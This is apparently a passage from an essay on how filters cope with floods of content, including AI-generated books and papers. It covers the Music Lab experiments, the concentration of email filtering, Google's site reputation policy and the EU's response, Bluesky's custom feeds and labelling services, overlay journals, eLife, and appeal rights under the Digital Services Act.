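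Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number and popularity of human-written books stayed stable, and that authors who had started before language models increased their output. They counted ratings across all of Amazon's categories, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured earnings in crowded genres. Readers can gain from more choice while each author earns less. Neither study proves that AI caused the changes, but the pattern across genres that Chakrabarty and colleagues found is what competition from AI books would produce.

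### Forty-eight songs and eight worlds

The case for open entry assumes that good work will rise once people can see it. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from people following one another.

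Downloads were more unequal in these worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs by popularity instead of in a grid. The songs that visitors liked best without seeing counts rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by 52 Metro, ranked 26th in the group without counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

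In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. Most songs kept much of their false popularity, although the very best recovered in time. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall. Bought votes could therefore keep affecting rankings even after a site removes the accounts that cast them.

An open ranking also makes false rejections, mainly of work that is good but not outstanding. In Music Lab, a song that happened to miss its first few downloads ended up near the bottom of the list, where few people tried it. Visitors there had only 48 songs to look through. With hundreds of thousands of new books a month, far more good ones will miss that early attention.

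### Newcomers in a flood

Newcomers depend most on early attention because they have no followers or past success to attract readers. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors a day who each try one new item, chosen at random, and the site recommends anything that gets five likes. Half the people who try a good item like it, compared with a tenth of those who try a poor one. With 100 new items a day, each gets ten tries on average, and a good one has a 56% chance of getting five likes. If the number of new items triples, each gets about three tries, and that chance drops to about 3%.

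If the site lowered its bar to two likes, a good item's chance of being recommended would recover to about 50%, but a poor item's would be about 4.5%, compared with 0.4% before the flood. The operator faces the same choice as a journal editor, between losing good newcomers and letting through more junk. More people willing to try new things would solve the problem, but readers who keep finding junk have good reason to stay with authors they know.

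There is some evidence of this crowding among researchers. Fourie cites a 2023 study of economics working papers by Lusher, Yang and Carrell. In weeks when more papers came out, each received fewer downloads and later had less success with journals and fewer citations. A paper's release week has little to do with its quality, so some good papers evidently lost readers to bad timing.

Other safeguards also disadvantage newcomers. Reputation systems give new accounts little weight, and an AI-text detector may wrongly flag an unknown author who has no record to cite in their defence. An established novelist who is wrongly flagged can rely on existing readers, and a Nobel laureate can probably rely on reviewers as well.

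## Who controls the filter

Someone wrongly rejected by one filter can try another, if another exists. Open systems don't guarantee that choice. Anyone can still set up a website or a mail server without asking permission, but a few companies came to do most of the filtering in both web search and email.

### Why email filtering favours size

A spam filter learns from its users' reports, so a filter with more users learns sooner. The spam campaign in the earlier example sent a million messages, enough to reach one mailbox in a hundred at a provider with 100 million, and users' reports soon identified it as spam. At the same rate, a firm that runs its own server for 200 employees would get two copies and probably no reports. It can subscribe to a blocklist, but then an outsider does part of its filtering.

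Small operators also have trouble sending mail, because the big providers judge senders by their record. If a small firm sends 30 messages a day to Gmail users and one recipient marks a message as spam, its spam rate that day is 3%, ten times the limit Google sets for bulk senders. Each firm that gives up and moves to a large provider adds its users' reports to that provider's data.

Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, measured this movement by identifying who receives mail for 93,538 popular domains. A domain's public record may list a mail server under the domain's own name even though Google runs it, so they also checked how each server identified itself when another computer connected to it. Artem Berezin, on the network operators' site RIPE Labs, published a newer snapshot of the million most popular domains. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* counted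 about 30 million domains, most of them small.

| Domains with mail service | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, June 2017 (Liu and colleagues) | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Same domains, June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Top million, July 2026 (Berezin) | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| About 30 million, 2026 (DNS Archive) | 12.0% | 9.6% | – |

The samples and counting methods differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. Within Berezin's series, the share of domains running their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%. Given the low figures in the last row, it would be an overstatement to say that two companies own email. But counting domains understates concentration, because a domain with one mailbox counts as much as gmail.com, which has an estimated 1.5 billion users.

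These figures don't show that filtering caused the moves, since hosted mail is also convenient and comes with calendars and documents. The growth of Proofpoint and Mimecast is better evidence, because their customers were buying filtering separately. Both companies receive a customer's mail, filter it and pass it on. Both grew between 2017 and 2021 and ranked among the five biggest recipients of mail for popular domains.

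The largest providers can also set rules for everyone who writes to their users. Google and Yahoo set the 2024 sender rules described earlier, which require bulk senders to prove which domain a message comes from and to offer a one-click way to unsubscribe. The authentication methods had been available for over a decade, but many senders had not used them. By Google's count, its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. A provider with 10,000 users could not have achieved this, because newsletters would have done without those readers.

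This is the clearest case of a central filter helping. The rule was public, senders could test whether they complied, and honest senders who failed could fix the problem in an afternoon. However, Google's figure measures authentication, not spam.

Some variety remains among email filters. Twilio, which sells email services, tells its customers that large providers use separate secret formulas and often classify the same message differently. But Microsoft applies one system to all its addresses, whether they end in hotmail.com, outlook.com or live.com, so there are fewer filters than email domains.

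### Google's rule on borrowed standing

In search, the dispute is about a rule Google introduced in March 2024 against outside material that exploits a site's good reputation, a practice known in the trade as *parasite SEO*. For example, a payday lender pays a respected newspaper to host its page, which then ranks highly because of the newspaper's standing. In May 2024, Google's staff began manually demoting sections of sites that hosted such material. That November, Google tightened the rule so that publishers could no longer avoid it by supervising the outside material.

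Some evidence suggests that results improved. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) relays a German observer's report that a search for coupon codes, which used to return many news websites, no longer had third-party pages near the top. This was only one search, and the observer did not test whether the replacement pages had better coupons.

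Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are normal income for news organisations. A manual demotion could remove a news organisation from search almost overnight, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Current reports that the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025, and that other publishers' groups raised similar concerns.

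The Commission opened an investigation on 13 November 2025 (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). It used the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places extra duties on the largest platforms and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. One duty is to give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the rule appeared to hit "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites.

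Google replied the same day with *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, which argues that readers of such a page mistake a scammer for a trusted website, and that sites that don't sell their standing lose out to those that do. It adds that smaller sites support the policy, that site owners can appeal, and that a German court had already found the policy valid and consistently applied.

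Google nevertheless offered changes in a document that Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) described in May. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that, from 30 August, manual demotions under the rule would no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own.

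*Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) explains the difference between separation and demotion. Suppose a coupon page earns 2 points on its own merits and 6 more from the newspaper that hosts it. Separation removes the 6 points, while demotion can push the page's score below 2. The same page may now appear near the top of results in Munich but be missing in Chicago.

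The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applies the new policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). It had not fined Google over this rule by early September. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from ITIF, an American think tank that opposes the DMA, argues that the change will make it easier for low-quality pages to exploit the reputation of respected sites in Europe. Whether that happens depends mostly on how quickly and how often Google separates sections, and Google's notice makes no commitment on either.

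### The risks of relying on one filter

When one company runs a filter that everyone uses, its errors reach everyone. In September 2023 Google changed its ranking to favour pages that help readers. PPC Land, a trade news site that takes the side of small publishers, reports that some small sites lost up to 95% of their traffic and that the first significant recoveries came nearly two years later. According to an analysis it cites, Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said many of the affected sites had "nothing wrong" with their content. The best-known victims are the ones who spoke up, so their losses are not typical, but they show how much one ranking change can hurt a business.

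If people used several search engines with the same error rate instead of one, good sites would lose as many visitors in total, but the loss would be spread across more sites. Suppose an engine wrongly buries 5% of good sites. If everyone uses it, one good site in twenty loses all its search visitors. If people divide evenly among ten such engines whose errors are independent, the average good site still loses 5% of its search visitors, but only about three in a million lose more than half.

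Improvements to a central filter also reach everyone at once, as the sender rules did. A newsletter that failed authentication could read the rule and comply, but the small publishers had no rule to check their pages against, and some spent two years guessing. Such a filter therefore does least harm when senders can test whether they meet its requirements.

*Owners and governments can influence the filter.* Google's owner, Alphabet, also sells services that appear in search results. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google ranks its own services, including those for comparing products, flights and lodging, more favourably than rivals'. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a €460 million fine and an order covering nine services. When Google changed its European results to comply,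 it warned that their quality would fall. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind the warning came from Google. The warning may be correct, but only Google has the data needed to check it.

A government needs to persuade only one company to change what people see in 30 countries, as the Commission did with the spam rule. Nobody outside Google can count how many of the demoted pages were honest, so outsiders can't tell whether that change was a correction or a mistake. The pressure also tends to come from people with the means to organise. PPC Land complains that large publishers got an investigation, while the small sites hurt in 2023 got none.

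Mail hosting also exposes users to foreign legal demands. In Liu and colleagues' data, 65% of the Brazilian domains used Google or Microsoft for mail. American law can compel both companies to hand over messages, wherever the customer lives.

*There may be nobody to appeal to.* Google notifies a site's owner when an employee demotes the site, and the owner can ask for reconsideration. A site that falls because the ranking formula changed gets no notice, since nobody made a decision about that site. Having people review every appeal would be expensive. If a filter buries a million items a day and 1% of the owners appeal, reviewing the appeals at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a day, the work of over 200 full-time staff. Without some limit, the number of appeals would grow with the amount of junk.

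Most of the world's searchers use Google, so everyone who wants to manipulate search results has a strong incentive to study how it ranks pages. PPC Land cites an estimate by the content strategist Lars Lofgren that one operation, Forbes Marketplace, was earning $300 million to $400 million a year from pages that relied on the reputation of Forbes magazine. In the study of product searches described earlier, a simple engine that nobody was trying to manipulate returned fewer affiliate pages than the commercial engines did.

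A large search engine can also punish manipulation more severely. A week after Lofgren published his investigation, Forbes's review section fell in the rankings for 1.7 million searches. No small search engine could have taken away that much of the reward in a week. But it was outsiders who found the scheme, which had been running in plain view on a well-known site.

### Many small gatekeepers

Journals are the obvious alternative to one big filter. There are thousands, they disagree, and a rejected author can try another. The benefit depends on their mistakes being independent, just as extra reviewers help less if they all consult the same chatbot.

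Suppose the original pool of 200 good papers and 800 poor ones is reviewed by committees that each accept 60% of good papers and 5% of poor ones. One committee could decide for the whole field, or five equally accurate journals could each decide separately, with authors trying them in turn until one accepts.

| | One committee | Five journals in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers published, of 200 | 120 | 198 |
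| Poor papers published, of 800 | 40 | 181 |
| Reviews of whole papers | 1,000 | 3,950 |
| *After 4,000 more poor papers arrive* | | |
| Poor papers published, of 4,800 | 240 | 1,086 |
| Reviews of whole papers | 5,000 | 22,050 |

The five journals lose almost no good work, but they publish more than four times as many poor papers and do about four times the reviewing. Most of the reviews go to poor papers that are rejected on their first submission. A flood makes this worse, because poor papers go through more journals than good ones.

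The table makes the single committee look better than it should, because it is based on the assumptions that authors cannot appeal or try again next year and that whoever runs the committee has no favourites. It also makes the journals look worse than they should, because readers know that some journals are stricter and can discount the rest. When submissions surge, though, small journals have few people to call on, and their submissions have recently grown fastest.

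Small mail servers are in a similar position. A mistake by one affects a few hundred people, and they can phone the person who runs it. But that person has only two copies of a spam campaign to learn from.

### Letting readers choose

Bluesky, a social network like Twitter, tries to separate posts from the filter. Users can replace the main feed with one that someone else has written, such as one that shows only posts about birds. Anyone can also run a *labelling service*, which attaches tags to posts or accounts. One volunteer service tags accounts that post AI-made images, and each subscriber decides whether to hide them, see a warning or ignore the tag. If a service makes mistakes, users can unsubscribe without losing their friends or posts.

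People have used these tools to make about 40,000 custom feeds, according to a 2024 study of the network by Leonhard Balduf and colleagues. Most of the feeds ran on a single outside service, so even here filtering was concentrated in one place. When hosting a feed takes effort, its maker is likely to use whatever tool makes hosting easiest.

Bluesky also still does the basic moderation. Everyone who uses the official app gets the company's own moderation and can add other services to it but not replace it. User reports to the company rose from 6.5 million in 2024 to nearly 10 million in 2025. A service that labels AI images can make a feed more pleasant, but someone has to remove fraud and illegal material for everyone, and that takes staff.

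In April 2025, Bluesky restricted 72 accounts in Turkey at the request of Turkish authorities, according to a Turkish free-speech group. It used a labelling service that the official app turns on based on a user's location. People in Turkey could still see the accounts through other apps built on the same network. Users of an ordinary platform would not have had this option, but it helped only people who knew about the other apps.

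### Journals built on archives, and reviewed preprints

An *overlay journal* applies the same separation to research. It leaves papers on a preprint server, has reviewers judge them, and publishes a list of links to the ones it accepts. A 2022 survey by Antti Rousi and Mikael Laakso found 34 such journals. One of the fastest-growing, the Open Journal of Astrophysics, doesn't charge authors and published 50 papers in 2023 and 120 in 2024.

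Overlay journals make publishing cheap, which helps editors compete with established titles. They don't save reviewers any time, and journals are short of reviewers during a flood. They also depend on their archive, so independent journals that use the same archive share its first filter. The astrophysics journal takes only papers that are on arXiv, so it cannot publish a paper that arXiv's moderators refuse, and the limit of two submissions a month applies to its authors as well. Avasthi notes that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting the limit.

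The biology journal eLife has gone further and, since 2023, has not rejected any paper after sending it to reviewers. It publishes each reviewed paper with the reviewers' reports and a short assessment, which grades importance on a scale from "useful" to "landmark" and evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". A reviewed paper therefore doesn't need a second set of reviewers to reach the public. Editors still turn away most submissions before review, so they would have to screen any flood of AI-generated papers.

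Much depends on filters outside the journal. In late 2024 Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, objected that eLife was publishing papers regardless of what reviewers thought. Clarivate now indexes only the papers whose evidence eLife rates "solid" or better, and eLife has lost its impact factor, the citation average that many universities use to judge journals. This in effect turned the graded assessments back into a pass or a fail. Authors whose universities use impact factors now have a reason to publish elsewhere, even if the assessments are informative.

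### The right to appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves platforms in charge of their filters but gives users ways to challenge filtering decisions. Since February 2024, a platform that removes or demotes a post has had to tell the author why. The author can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the author can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

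People use these rights heavily. The Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies handled over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

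Those rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But 50 million reversals means platforms wrongly restricted a lot of material, and most of the people who posted it would have had no remedy if they had not complained. The independent bodies are a much smaller safeguard. For every case they handled in those six months, the platforms' own systems handled tens of thousands.

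The law also limits the burden on platforms. They need not give reasons for removing deceptive commercial material posted in bulk, so an honest author whom a filter mistakes for a spammer may not get an explanation. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules. This spares them from hiring staff they could not afford, but their users must rely on the company's goodwill when they complain.

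These appeal rights apply to platforms that host users' posts, which generally excludes search engines. Google's August notice partly fills this gap by letting "eligible" sites take disputes over manual demotions to mediation after a request for reconsideration fails, but it doesn't define which sites are eligible. Mediation also doesn't cover small publishers that lose their readers because Google changes its ranking formula, as many did in 2023.
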